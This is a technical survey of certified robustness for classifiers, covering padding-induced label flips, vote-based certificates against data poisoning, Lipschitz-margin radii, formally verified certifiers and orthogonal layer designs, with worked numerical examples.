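Fine-tuning a model to widen its margins can make label flips rarer without reducing the largest margin at which a flip can occur. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports this result for a penalty on margins smaller than twice a chosen quantile of the measured noise. A target based on a quantile excludes the largest errors, and widening typical margins does not limit them.

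### Padding that changes the input

Texts in a batch have different lengths, so the software fills up the shorter ones with blank tokens, called padding. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token according to its position. With the padding on the left, a text of five tokens occupies positions 3 to 7 in a row of width 8 and positions 7 to 11 in a row of width 12. The model ignores the blanks, but the real tokens get different position vectors in the two rows. The network therefore processes a different input in each case, and the scores would differ even without rounding.

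Changing the padded width had a much larger effect than rounding. It changed 20.1% of the labels from the left-padded GPT-2 classifiers but none from BERT classifiers, which are padded on the right, so every real token keeps its position. Large margins also gave less protection against padding changes than against rounding. Among predictions with a logit margin of at least 4, padding changed 363 of 120,751 labels, while switching number format or device changed none at such margins in 3.65 million comparisons.

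These flips are consistent with the margin theorem, which holds for any score change whose size we know. The limit applied here was measured for rounding error, and padding changed the scores by more than that. In the largest GPT-2 models, the biggest score change averaged 20.8 even among predictions that kept their labels. A limit of that size would require a margin above 40.

Numbering the real tokens from zero, wherever they sit in the row, removes the cause. With models trained and served this way, Kasa, Kasa and Negi saw no label changes in 25,986 comparisons. When they restored the old numbering in the same models, 5,769 labels changed. The numbering must be the same in training and service, because changing it only in service lowered accuracy by up to 9.88 percentage points.

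The other texts in a batch can also change a text's scores. Some systems store intermediate values as 8-bit integers and choose the rounding scale from the largest value in the whole batch, so one user's text affects how the system rounds the values for another's. In batches of 256, replacing only the other texts changed 3.65% of a GPT-2 classifier's labels. Using a fixed scale removed the effect. Without a fixed scale, a limit on score changes measured with one set of accompanying texts may not hold with another.

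### Votes from separately trained models

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts some of the examples a classifier learns from. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defence based on voting. The defence splits the training set into k parts, using a fixed rule that assigns each example by its content, and trains one model on each part. The models then vote on the label of each new input. Adding or removing one training example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

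The scores here are vote counts. Let n_w be the winner's votes and n_j those of a rival j. At worst, an attacker who controls r voters moves r votes from w to j, leaving w with n_w − r votes and j with n_j + r. Each switched vote closes the gap by two. This agrees with the ℓ1 rule, since one vote lost and one gained make a change of size 2.

Whole-number votes often tie, so the tie rule matters. Suppose that the label listed first wins a tie, and let t_j be 1 if j comes before w in the list and 0 if it comes after. Then w stays ahead of j as long as

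n_w − r ≥ n_j + r + t_j.

Solving for r and taking the most dangerous rival gives the certificate:

r = (n_w − the largest n_j + t_j) / 2, rounded down.

With six votes for cat and four for dog, switching one vote from cat to dog produces a 5–5 tie, which goes to the class listed first. If cat is listed first, the certificate is (6 − 4)/2 = 1, so the label stays cat even if one voter is corrupted. If dog is listed first, the certificate is (6 − 5)/2, which rounds down to 0.

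*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) explains that with k voters, one poisoned example can shrink the gap in vote shares by at most 2/k, or 0.2 percentage points for 1,000 voters. But each of those 1,000 voters learns from only a thousandth of the data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training examples.

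An attacker must use the same corrupted voters against every test input, but this certificate treats each input separately, as if the attacker could choose the best voters to corrupt for each one. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a collective certificate that finds the smallest share of a test set that can remain correct under one attack. For each input, corrupting a voter narrows the gap between the winner and the runner-up by two votes if the voter backed the winner, by one if it backed a third label, and not at all if it backed the runner-up.

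### Looking inside the voters

The vote count assumes that one corrupted example can change any voter's answer, although many voters are harder to change. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for attacks that flip training labels. Its method, EnsembleCert, first finds the fewest label flips that would move each voter to each possible answer. It then searches for the combination of moves that overturns the result with the fewest flips in total.

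Suppose again that cat leads dog by six votes to four and wins ties. The attacker has to switch two of cat's voters. If the six voters need 3, 5, 8, 8, 9 and 12 flipped training labels to switch to dog, switching the two easiest takes 3 + 5 = 8 flips. The prediction therefore survives any seven flips, whereas the vote count alone certifies it against only one.

With more labels the choice is harder, because moving a voter from cat to rabbit also closes the gap between cat and dog, but by only one vote. The search becomes a form of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items by weight and value, and solving it takes time that grows with the square of the number of voters. For each rival, the method only has to find the smallest attack that lets that rival overtake the original winner, because the prediction still changes if a third label ends up in front.

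The gain is largest when there are few voters. With ten voters, counting votes alone can never certify more than five flips, even if all ten agree. EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 flips on CIFAR-10 with ten voters and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the medians were 356 flips with 12 voters and 82 with 1,200. As the parts of the training set get smaller, a single flip becomes more likely to change a voter's vote, and eventually EnsembleCert certifies no more than the vote count does.

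These figures apply to idealised voters, because the exact count for each voter comes from a mathematical equivalence that holds for infinitely wide networks and only approximately for real ones. In several experiments, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that one model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the corresponding group of voters. Splitting the data makes a certificate easy to obtain, but it may discard robustness that a direct analysis could prove.

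### Unanswered questions

A classifier may have to make a prediction before someone has answered every question. *Can the Remaining Answers Change the Prediction?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of whether the missing answers could change that prediction. The test applies to models in which each answer changes the scores by an amount that does not depend on the other answers.

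The predicted label's smallest possible lead over a rival is its lead from the answers already given, plus the least favorable contribution each missing answer could make. For example, suppose "absent" leads "present" by 0.5 and two yes-or-no questions remain.

| Question | Change in the lead if "yes" | Change in the lead if "no" |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Second | +0.1 | −0.4 |

The worst case is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.1, so answering "no" to both questions would change the prediction to "present". If the second answer is "yes", the worst case rises to 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the first answer can no longer change the prediction. If the second answer is "no", the worst case stays at −0.1. A new answer can never lower the worst case, because the worst case already includes the most harmful answer to each question.

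With more than two labels, the calculation is repeated for each rival. The prediction is safe exactly when every worst-case lead is positive. If any lead is negative, the calculation also gives a set of answers that would change the prediction. Twenty-five missing answers with three options each can be filled in about 847 billion ways, but the calculation needs only 25 minimum values for each rival.

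Siddappa and colleagues applied the test to 108 clinicians who had rated symptoms in simulated psychiatric interviews. A model used some of a clinician's ratings to predict the others. In one case it predicted "absent" after 25 of 50 ratings, with a worst-case lead of −0.0087. One more rating raised the lead to 0.0410, which settled the prediction.

Such cases were uncommon. For the most accurate model, half of the ratings were enough to certify only 5.4% of predictions. In a second dataset, of expert-annotated counselling sessions, the figure was 10.5%. When the most influential ratings were collected first, these shares rose to 13.7% and 28.6%. The test is hard to pass because it allows for every combination of missing ratings, including very unlikely ones.

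High coverage can also come with lower accuracy. A simpler model that considered only how often a clinician had used each rating certified 81.3% of its predictions for the clinicians, but it was correct 63% of the time, compared with 77% for the more accurate model. Its predictions were easy to certify partly because they depended little on the individual answers. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction matches the one the model would make from all the answers. Even with all the answers, the more accurate model was wrong in 22.1% of the clinicians' cases and 32.2% of the counselling cases.

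### A threshold from measured displacements

Votes and missing answers have known limits, but we can't tell by inspecting an image classifier how far its scores will move when a photograph is slightly blurred. Kalita and Singh estimate a limit from data using split-conformal prediction. They consider six mild alterations: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their rule has four steps.

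1. Take a calibration set of images, which need no labels. Run the classifier on each image and on its six altered versions.
2. For each image, find the largest Euclidean distance that any alteration moved the scores, and multiply it by √2. By the ℓ2 rule, a margin above this value guarantees that none of the six flips the label.
3. Choose an error level, such as 5%. Sort the values and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, where n is the number of images. For 1,000 images this is the 951st smallest.
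4. Certify a new image if its margin is larger than that threshold.

The last step runs the classifier only once, on the unaltered image. It works because a certified image whose label changes must have a value from step 2 above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its value is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top 50, which has a probability of 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

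The argument requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the calibration images and the new one is equally likely. This holds for random draws from one collection, but not when the rule is calibrated on daytime photographs and then used at night.

The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that the 5% is an average over calibration sets, new images and the random noise in the alterations, so the rate can be higher for some kinds of image. The 5% limit applies to the share of all images that are both certified and flipped, so the flip rate among certified images can also be higher. If the rule certifies 23.2% of images, the guarantee allows more than a fifth of those to flip.

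Kalita and Singh tested the rule in 84 runs, using convolutional networks and transformers on four image datasets.

| Error level | Images certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run | Accuracy, certified images | Accuracy, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

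No run exceeded its limit. At the 5% level, about one certified image in a thousand flipped. The rule is this conservative because it is based on the most harmful direction of movement, which mild alterations seldom take. Certified images also tended to be classified correctly more often in these data, but the guarantee does not cover correctness.

At the 5% level, the rule certified 63.5% of images for transformers on STL-10, a set of small colour photographs, but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The guarantee is uninformative for the convolutional networks, because the share of images both certified and flipped would stay below 5% even if every certified image flipped. A stricter error level would give a more meaningful limit but certify even fewer images.

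### Adversaries and distribution shift

The threshold reflects how far the scores moved under six particular alterations, so it gives no guarantee for others, even smaller ones. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the images about half as much as extra brightness did in the ℓ2 norm, but it flipped 21.7% of predictions, while brightness flipped 2.8%. The rule therefore does not give a radius in input space.

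It gives no protection against an adversary either. On four other CIFAR-10 networks, a standard attack that moved each pixel value by at most 4/255 changed 98% of the predictions. A classifier can also give an attacked image the wrong label with very high confidence, so a rule based only on the margin could certify that image.

Distribution shift, a change in the kind of images the classifier receives, breaks the assumption of exchangeability. Kalita and Singh set thresholds on clean CIFAR-10 images and applied them to images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The rule certified between 0.02% and 0.8% of the corrupted images, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% of the clean ones in the same runs. None of the certified images flipped, but so few were certified that this is weak evidence that the rule is safe under shift. If a shift makes the scores move further while the margins stay large,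 the old threshold will be too low, and the clean margin alone is not enough to detect this.

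## From score margin to input radius

A Lipschitz constant limits how far the scores can move under any input change of a given size, whereas a threshold set from measurements covers only the kinds of change that someone measured. Dividing the score-space radius by the Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius in input space. The hard part is finding a constant that is guaranteed to be large enough to bound the scores' movement but small enough to give a useful radius.

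### The certificate with one Lipschitz constant

Let F be the function that turns an input into its score vector, and let L be its Lipschitz constant or any larger number. With the ℓ2 norm in both spaces, an input change δ moves the scores by at most L times its length:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L × ‖δ‖₂.

The label survives every score change shorter than m/√2. It therefore survives every input change for which L × ‖δ‖₂ is less than m/√2, which means whenever

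‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2 × L).

A photograph with a margin of 1.5 has a certified radius of about 1.06 if L is 1 and about 0.11 if L is 10. Anyone who knows L can compute the radius with one run of the classifier and one division.

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this ℓ2 version, and Brau and colleagues give the general form. If L is the Lipschitz constant with the ℓp norm in both spaces, the certified radius is

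m / (2^(1/q) × L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For ℓ∞, the certified radius is m/(2L), so certifying input changes up to ε requires a margin m above 2Lε. The factor of 2 is needed because the top score can fall by Lε while a rival's score rises by Lε.

Published statements sometimes get the constant wrong. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result of Tsuzuku and colleagues as a radius of m/L, without the √2. If a classifier returns its two inputs as its two scores, L is 1 and the margin at the input (1, 0) is 1, so m/L gives a radius of 1. But the scores tie at (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 away. The formula m/L is correct only if L is the largest rate at which the margin itself can change.

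The certificate is tight for the same classifier, whose true distance to the boundary, 0.71, is exactly m/(√2 × L). Multiplying the classifier's scores by a constant gives a tight example for any other L, and the same construction works in every ℓp norm. Therefore, no formula that uses only m and L can guarantee a larger radius. The true distance for a particular network can still be many times larger, but proving this requires more information about the network.

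### A separate constant for each pair of labels

The label changes when a rival closes its gap with the winner, so it is enough to bound how quickly each gap can change. Let L_wj be the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the winner's score and rival j's. An input change of size ε shrinks that gap by at most L_wj × ε. The certified radius is then the smallest value, over all rivals, of

(s_w − s_j) / L_wj.

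By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, L_wj is at most √2 × L, so with exact constants the pairwise radius is at least as large as the basic one.

Most networks compute each score as a weighted sum of the features from the layer before. Let w_j be the list of weights for label j, and let L_sub be the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer. The features move by at most L_sub × ε, so

L_wj ≤ L_sub × ‖w_w − w_j‖₂.

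This is the second proposition of Tsuzuku and colleagues, who used it in their experiments. It gives credit for weights that two labels share.

A linear classifier has no earlier layers, so the pairwise formula gives the exact distance to the boundary, as Hein and Andriushchenko point out. Suppose cat's score is 1.5 above dog's and 3.0 above rabbit's, and cat's weights differ from dog's by a vector of length 3 and from rabbit's by one of length 10. The input must move at least 1.5/3 = 0.5 to tie cat with dog, and at least 3.0/10 = 0.3 to tie cat with rabbit. The nearest class is again rabbit, which has the third-highest score, and the certified radius is 0.3.

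The basic certificate gives a much smaller radius here. It divides dog's gap of 1.5 by √2 × L, which must be at least 10 because no L_wj can exceed it and rabbit's is 10. The radius is therefore at most 1.5/10 = 0.15. This combines dog's small gap with rabbit's steep slope, although no single rival has both.

### Bounding L layer by layer

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly for every network. Practical methods instead bound each layer and combine the results. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove the rules for combining two functions with ℓ2 constants L₁ and L₂:

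- If one function feeds into the other, the constant is at most L₁ × L₂.
- If their outputs are added, as in a layer with a skip connection, it is at most L₁ + L₂.
- If their outputs are placed side by side in one longer list, it is at most √(L₁² + L₂²).

If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, its constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Adding fixed offsets, called biases, doesn't change the constant because they cancel when one output is subtracted from another. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a constant of 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart.

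A bound that is too large is still sound, but the excess multiplies from layer to layer. Earlier work gave a constant of 1 for both softmax and the S-shaped sigmoid activation. Luo and colleagues correct these to the exact values, 1/2 for softmax and 1/4 for sigmoid. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 would make the bound on L about a million times larger.

Even if every layer's Lipschitz constant is exact, their product can be larger than the network's true constant. The product is exact only if some input change is stretched as much as possible by every layer, and such a change may not exist. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. ReLU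 adds further slack because it can remove part of a change that the bound counts in full.

Some layers have no finite constant to multiply. Brau and colleagues explain that the standard attention layer in language models weights its input by factors that depend on the input, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. These certificates therefore apply to a transformer only if its attention is modified or its inputs are restricted to a bounded set.

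### A tiny network, worked by hand

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two labels is small enough to compare the bounds with the truth:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁ + 0.2

At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1. The scores are 2.0 and 1.2, so the classifier predicts the first label with a margin of 0.8.

The first weight matrix stretches every input change by a factor of √2. The second, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), stretches a change by a factor of at most about 1.62. The product of these factors is about 2.29, so the basic certificate gives a radius of 0.8/(√2 × 2.29) ≈ 0.25.

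For the pairwise certificate, we subtract the second row of the last layer from the first, which leaves (0, 1), a vector of length 1. The gap can therefore change at a rate of at most √2 × 1 ≈ 1.41, and the radius is 0.8/1.41 ≈ 0.57.

The gap is h₂ − 0.2, so the labels tie when x₁ − x₂ = 0.2. The nearest such point to (1, 0) is (0.6, 0.4). The true distance is therefore about 0.57, and the pairwise certificate is exact.

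The basic certificate is less than half as large, even though 2.29 is the network's exact ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, because it measures the movement of the whole score vector. The input change that moves the scores furthest raises y₁ by 1.95 and y₂ by 1.20 per unit of input change. Most of this movement is shared by both scores, so the gap between them changes by only 0.74.

In the ℓ∞ norm, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which is 2 for both layers. Their product is 4, so the basic radius is 0.8/(2 × 4) = 0.1. The product overestimates the network's exact ℓ∞ constant, which is 2. The pairwise calculation again gives the true distance.

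| Method | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, product of layer constants | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Basic, exact Lipschitz constant | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Pairwise, last-layer weight differences | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| True distance | 0.57 | 0.4 |

The pairwise result is exact here because, along the whole path to the boundary, both hidden units stay active and the gap shrinks at its maximum rate. Larger networks rarely meet both conditions.

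### Bounds that hold only near the input

A global constant must hold even where the scores change fastest. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that this is a poor fit for a good classifier, whose scores would ideally be nearly constant across large regions and change sharply between them. Those sharp transitions would determine the constant even for inputs far from them.

The certificate uses only the gradients inside a ball of radius R around the input. For each rival class, it divides the score gap at the input by the largest ℓq norm of that gap's gradient anywhere in the ball. The certified radius is the smallest of these quotients, capped at R because the gradients outside the ball are unknown. Any R gives a valid certificate, so one can try several values and keep the largest certified radius.

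Suppose the gap between two scores stays at 1 while the input moves by up to 0.9 in any direction, then falls at a rate of 10, so the labels tie at a distance of 1.0. The global certificate gives 1/10 = 0.1. Within a ball of radius R = 0.9, the slope is zero, so the gap cannot close and the local certificate is the full 0.9. If R is slightly larger, the ball includes the steep part and the local certificate falls back to 0.1.

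In experiments, Hein and Andriushchenko found local constants up to eight times smaller than the bounds from global constants. Their theorem required smooth scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks (2018)* extended it to ReLU networks, whose scores have corners, by assuming only Lipschitz continuity.

The largest gradient in the ball is hard to find. Hein and Andriushchenko noted that the computation needed to bound it increases rapidly with the number of layers. One can instead sample gradients at many points, but the sample may miss the largest one. The estimated slope is then too low, and the resulting radius may be larger than the true distance.

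Zhang and colleagues use local estimates to detect attacks, with a guarantee for only some of them. Their detector applies the certificate in reverse. If an attacker changed the label with a move of size ε, moving back by ε changes it again. So if L is a valid bound, the altered image's certified radius is at most ε and its margin is at most √2 × L × ε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin up to that limit then catches every successful attack of size ε or less.

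When a local estimate replaces L, the proof applies only to inputs where the estimate is high enough. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every tested adversarial example within the size limit, but the proof covered only 62–82% of them. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of unaltered pictures. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

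### How loose the bounds are in practice

In 2018 Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated where a small image classifier lost certified radius. They compared the radius from their layer-by-layer bound with the radii that the true global and local constants would give, and then with the smallest change an attack needed. Each entry in the table is the factor by which the distance grows from one of these values to the next.

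| Step | Ordinary training | Margin training |
|---|---|---|
| From the computed bound to the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| From the global to the local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| From the local constant to the attack's distance | 1.82 | 1.15 |

Margin training, the paper's own method, penalises the network when its margins are too small for its Lipschitz bound. For the ordinary network, the three factors multiply to about 80, and almost all of that comes from the layer-by-layer calculation. For the margin-trained network, the median ratio of the attack's distance to the certified radius was 1.72. Its median certified radius was 1.02, larger than the median change that fooled the ordinary network, 0.97.

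These factors are estimates. Tsuzuku and colleagues used the largest gradients they could find in place of the true constants, which could be larger but not smaller. An attack may also miss the nearest adversarial example. Both errors make the computed bound look looser than it is.

A better bound on L cannot give a large certified radius to a network whose labels change under tiny alterations. In Brau and colleagues' example, the ResNet-56 lost its margin of 10.2 when the picture changed by about 0.07. That is an average rate of nearly 150 per unit, so L must be at least about 100, and no method could certify a radius above about 0.07 for that picture. The network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34, one-thirtieth of the ResNet's.

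Certificates don't have to be small, however. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples (2018)* shows that if examples from two classes are always at least c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c gives them scores of +1 and −1. The sign of the score, which is the label, then stays the same when an example moves by less than c/2. This distance was far larger than anyone could certify at the time. The proof shows that such a function exists for a given set of examples, but not how to train a network to be one or whether its labels would be right on new images.

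### When the computed constant is too small

Underestimating L makes the certified radius too large, so the certificate may cover changes that flip the label. Power iteration, the most common way to compute a spectral norm, can cause such an underestimate. Overestimating L only makes the radius smaller.

Power iteration starts from a random vector and multiplies it repeatedly by the matrix and then by its transpose. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches the final vector. The matrix stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below, and stopping early gives an underestimate. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the most stretched direction, the method may never find that direction.

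Gram iteration computes an upper bound on the spectral norm that tightens with each round. Each round replaces the matrix with its transpose times itself, which squares the spectral norm and makes the largest stretch dominate the others. The method then takes the Frobenius norm of the result, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Taking one square root per round undoes the squaring and gives a bound for the original matrix.

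For a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second unchanged, the true spectral norm is 2. Starting power iteration from (1, 1) gives:

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If the program stopped at 1.581, every radius that depended on this layer would be about 26% too large. Similar errors in several layers would multiply.

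*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings (2024)* proves that Gram iteration gives an upper bound at every step and converges quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step once the estimate is close. Each step multiplies whole matrices, which takes more computation than multiplying a matrix by a vector. But *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration (2023)* notes that graphics processors multiply matrices very quickly, and that the method does not depend on a random start.

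Tsuzuku and colleagues had already recognised the problem in 2018. They proved an error limit for power iteration that holds with a probability of more than about 20% for one random start. Taking the largest limit from several independent starts reduces the chance of failure exponentially, to about 1% with 20 starts. They also suggested singular value decomposition, a standard method that computes the norm accurately but needs more computation.

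### A formally verified certifier

A program that applies a correct theorem can still contain mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published code for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, which uses pairwise Lipschitz constants. They found two programming errors and a weakness caused by rounding, in addition to the code's reliance on power iteration.

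One error made the program compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small for networks with certain unusual weights. Tobler and colleagues built an ordinary, fragile digit classifier with such weights, and the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test digits that the program had certified. Someone could publish such a network and convince others that it was robust. The other error made the program certify the label at any radius when all the scores were equal, although the margin was zero. The rounding problem made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero for some networks with very small weights.

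Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose software checks proofs that programs meet their specifications. They specified that if the program certifies an output, no input change within the stated radius can alter the label. The program computes once, for every pair of labels, an upper bound using Gram iteration and the differences between last-layer weights. It stores numbers as exact fractions, and when it shortens them to save time, it adds a bound on the error. Certifying an output then takes about 8 milliseconds, regardless of the network's size.

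The stricter method's results were close to those of the unverified program. On a handwritten-digit network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test outputs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. Attacks showed that the true share of robust outputs was at most 1.72 percentage points above the verified figure. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, its certified accuracy was 79.54% at a radius of 0.25, 0.03 points below the unverified result.

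The method worked less well on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was 35.95% at a radius of 0.141, while the best unverified methods at the time reached 78.1% with more advanced networks. Computing the constants took hours. The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which limits the accuracy of the classifiers it can certify.

Its proof, checked in Dafny, also assumes several standard mathematical facts, including the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, without proving them. The specification describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds its results. A complete guarantee would have to bound that rounding error and subtract its effect from the margin.

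### Ranking fragile inputs without a certificate

A margin can show which inputs are most fragile even when L is unknown. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls a classifier margin-consistent if sorting inputs by logit margin gives the same order as sorting them by true distance to the decision boundary.

A margin threshold can separate robust from fragile inputs at every radius exactly when ranking the inputs by margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the nearest label change. If the two orders agree, the largest margin among the fragile inputs at a given radius serves as the threshold. If the rankings order two inputs differently, then at some radius the one with the larger margin is fragile and the other is robust, so no threshold can classify both correctly.

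To test this on real networks, Ngnawé and colleagues took 32 adversarially trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used an attack to estimate each test picture's ℓ∞ distance to the boundary, then compared the order of these distances with that of the margins using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the classifiers. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.75 means that the margins and the estimated distances put 87.5% of pairs of pictures in the same order.

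For these 30 classifiers, a threshold that caught 95% of the pictures vulnerable at 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust ones. The other two classifiers had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43, and the same test flagged more than 80% of their robust pictures. One of those two was among the most robust classifiers in the study, so robustness does not ensure that the margin is a good guide to distance. For both, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network that used the classifier's internal features to predict the order of the distances, which raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

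Ngnawé and colleagues hypothesize that margin consistency can arise when the layers before the final one stretch distances towards the boundary by about the same factor for every input. They also tried dividing each score gap by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, as in the pairwise certificate. This changed little for most of the classifiers, because every pair of weight vectors was roughly the same distance apart.

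A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee margin consistency. If L is 1, an input at distance 0.3 from the boundary can have a margin of 0.4, while another at distance 0.6 has a margin of only 0.2. Both margins are within the Lipschitz limits of about 0.42 and 0.85, but they rank the inputs in the wrong order. Margin consistency does not provide a certificate either. A perfect ranking shows which input's label would change first, but not whether that takes a change of 0.5 or 0.005.

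The ranking is still useful for deciding which inputs to check with slower methods. It also reduces the number of pictures that must be attacked in testing. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only 500 pictures to set a threshold, then used it to accurately estimate the margin-consistent classifiers' accuracy under attack on all 10,000. They tested the ranking on ordinary pictures and left inputs designed to make it fail for later work.

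Their method is intended for networks trained to resist attacks. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity (2026)*, which applies the idea to microscope images of lung cancer, notes that the distance to the boundary is a poor guide in networks without such training, because nearly all inputs lie close to the boundary and there are few robust ones to separate out. The margin can still be informative in these networks for milder changes, such as slight blur or rotation. Kalita and Singh tested such changes on convolutional networks and found that the distance the scores moved was almost unrelated to the margin, with a rank correlation of −0.02. The labels that changed were therefore mostly those with small margins.

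A threshold based on attacks is only as reliable as the attacks. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks with 10-step and 200-step versions of the same attack. One network kept 60.1% of its correct labels under the shorter attack but only 8.4% under the longer one, while another lost only 2 percentage points. Across all 42, the share of correct labels that survived the shorter attack had almost no rank correlation (−0.006) with the additional share lost under the longer one. A better predictor was how much more the 10-step attack reduced the margin than a single step did, relative to the reduction predicted from the slope at the original image. Its correlation with the additional loss of labels was 0.811.

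## Building and training networks with large certified radii

The certified radius is the margin divided by a multiple of L, so getting large radii involves building a network whose L is small and known, and training it to have wide margins within that limit.

Wide margins alone do not guarantee a large certified radius, because scaling up the scores widens the margin but also scales up L by the same factor, which leaves the radius unchanged. Ordinary training encourages this scaling because it usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct label's softmax probability. If the picture with scores of (4.0, 2.5, 1.0) does show a cat, multiplying the scores by ten lowers this loss from 0.24 to almost zero. In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues add that widening the score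 margin may not move the decision boundary away from the input, because the scores can change rapidly near the boundary.

A small L is also not enough by itself to give large certified radii. Brau and colleagues note that a network with an L of 1 can give certificates that are valid but close to zero if it is trained without regard to its margins.

### Three ways to constrain a layer

Most designs stack 1-Lipschitz layers, which never stretch a change, so L is at most 1 for the whole network. The layers also should not shrink changes much. If each of ten layers shrinks a change to 80% of its length, the scores move only about 11% as far as the bound allows, which makes the margins narrower. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity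 matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

The loosest way to get such matrices is to add a penalty to the loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from I. Brau and colleagues show that one gradient step on this penalty, with the right step size, turns each singular value σ of W (the factor by which W stretches one of its principal directions) into σ(3 − σ²)/2. Repeated steps take a value of 0.8 to 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. In practice there is time for only a few such steps after each change to the weights, so W ends up only close to orthogonal, and certifying the network still requires computing a valid bound on L.

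With parameterisation, the layer stores unrestricted numbers θ and computes W from them with a formula that makes the layer 1-Lipschitz for every θ, so training can adjust θ in the usual way. The simplest formula divides a matrix by its spectral norm, but this leaves the smaller singular values below 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, instead repeat the σ(3 − σ²)/2 update inside the layer, two or three times per pass during training and at least 15 times at the end.

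Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a formula that needs no repetition:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

W reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 0), W turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4), which has the same length. Avoiding repeated approximation also makes the certificate safer. Lai and colleagues found that LOT, a competing layer that relies on such approximation, lost its orthogonality when they initialized it with a common choice of weights.

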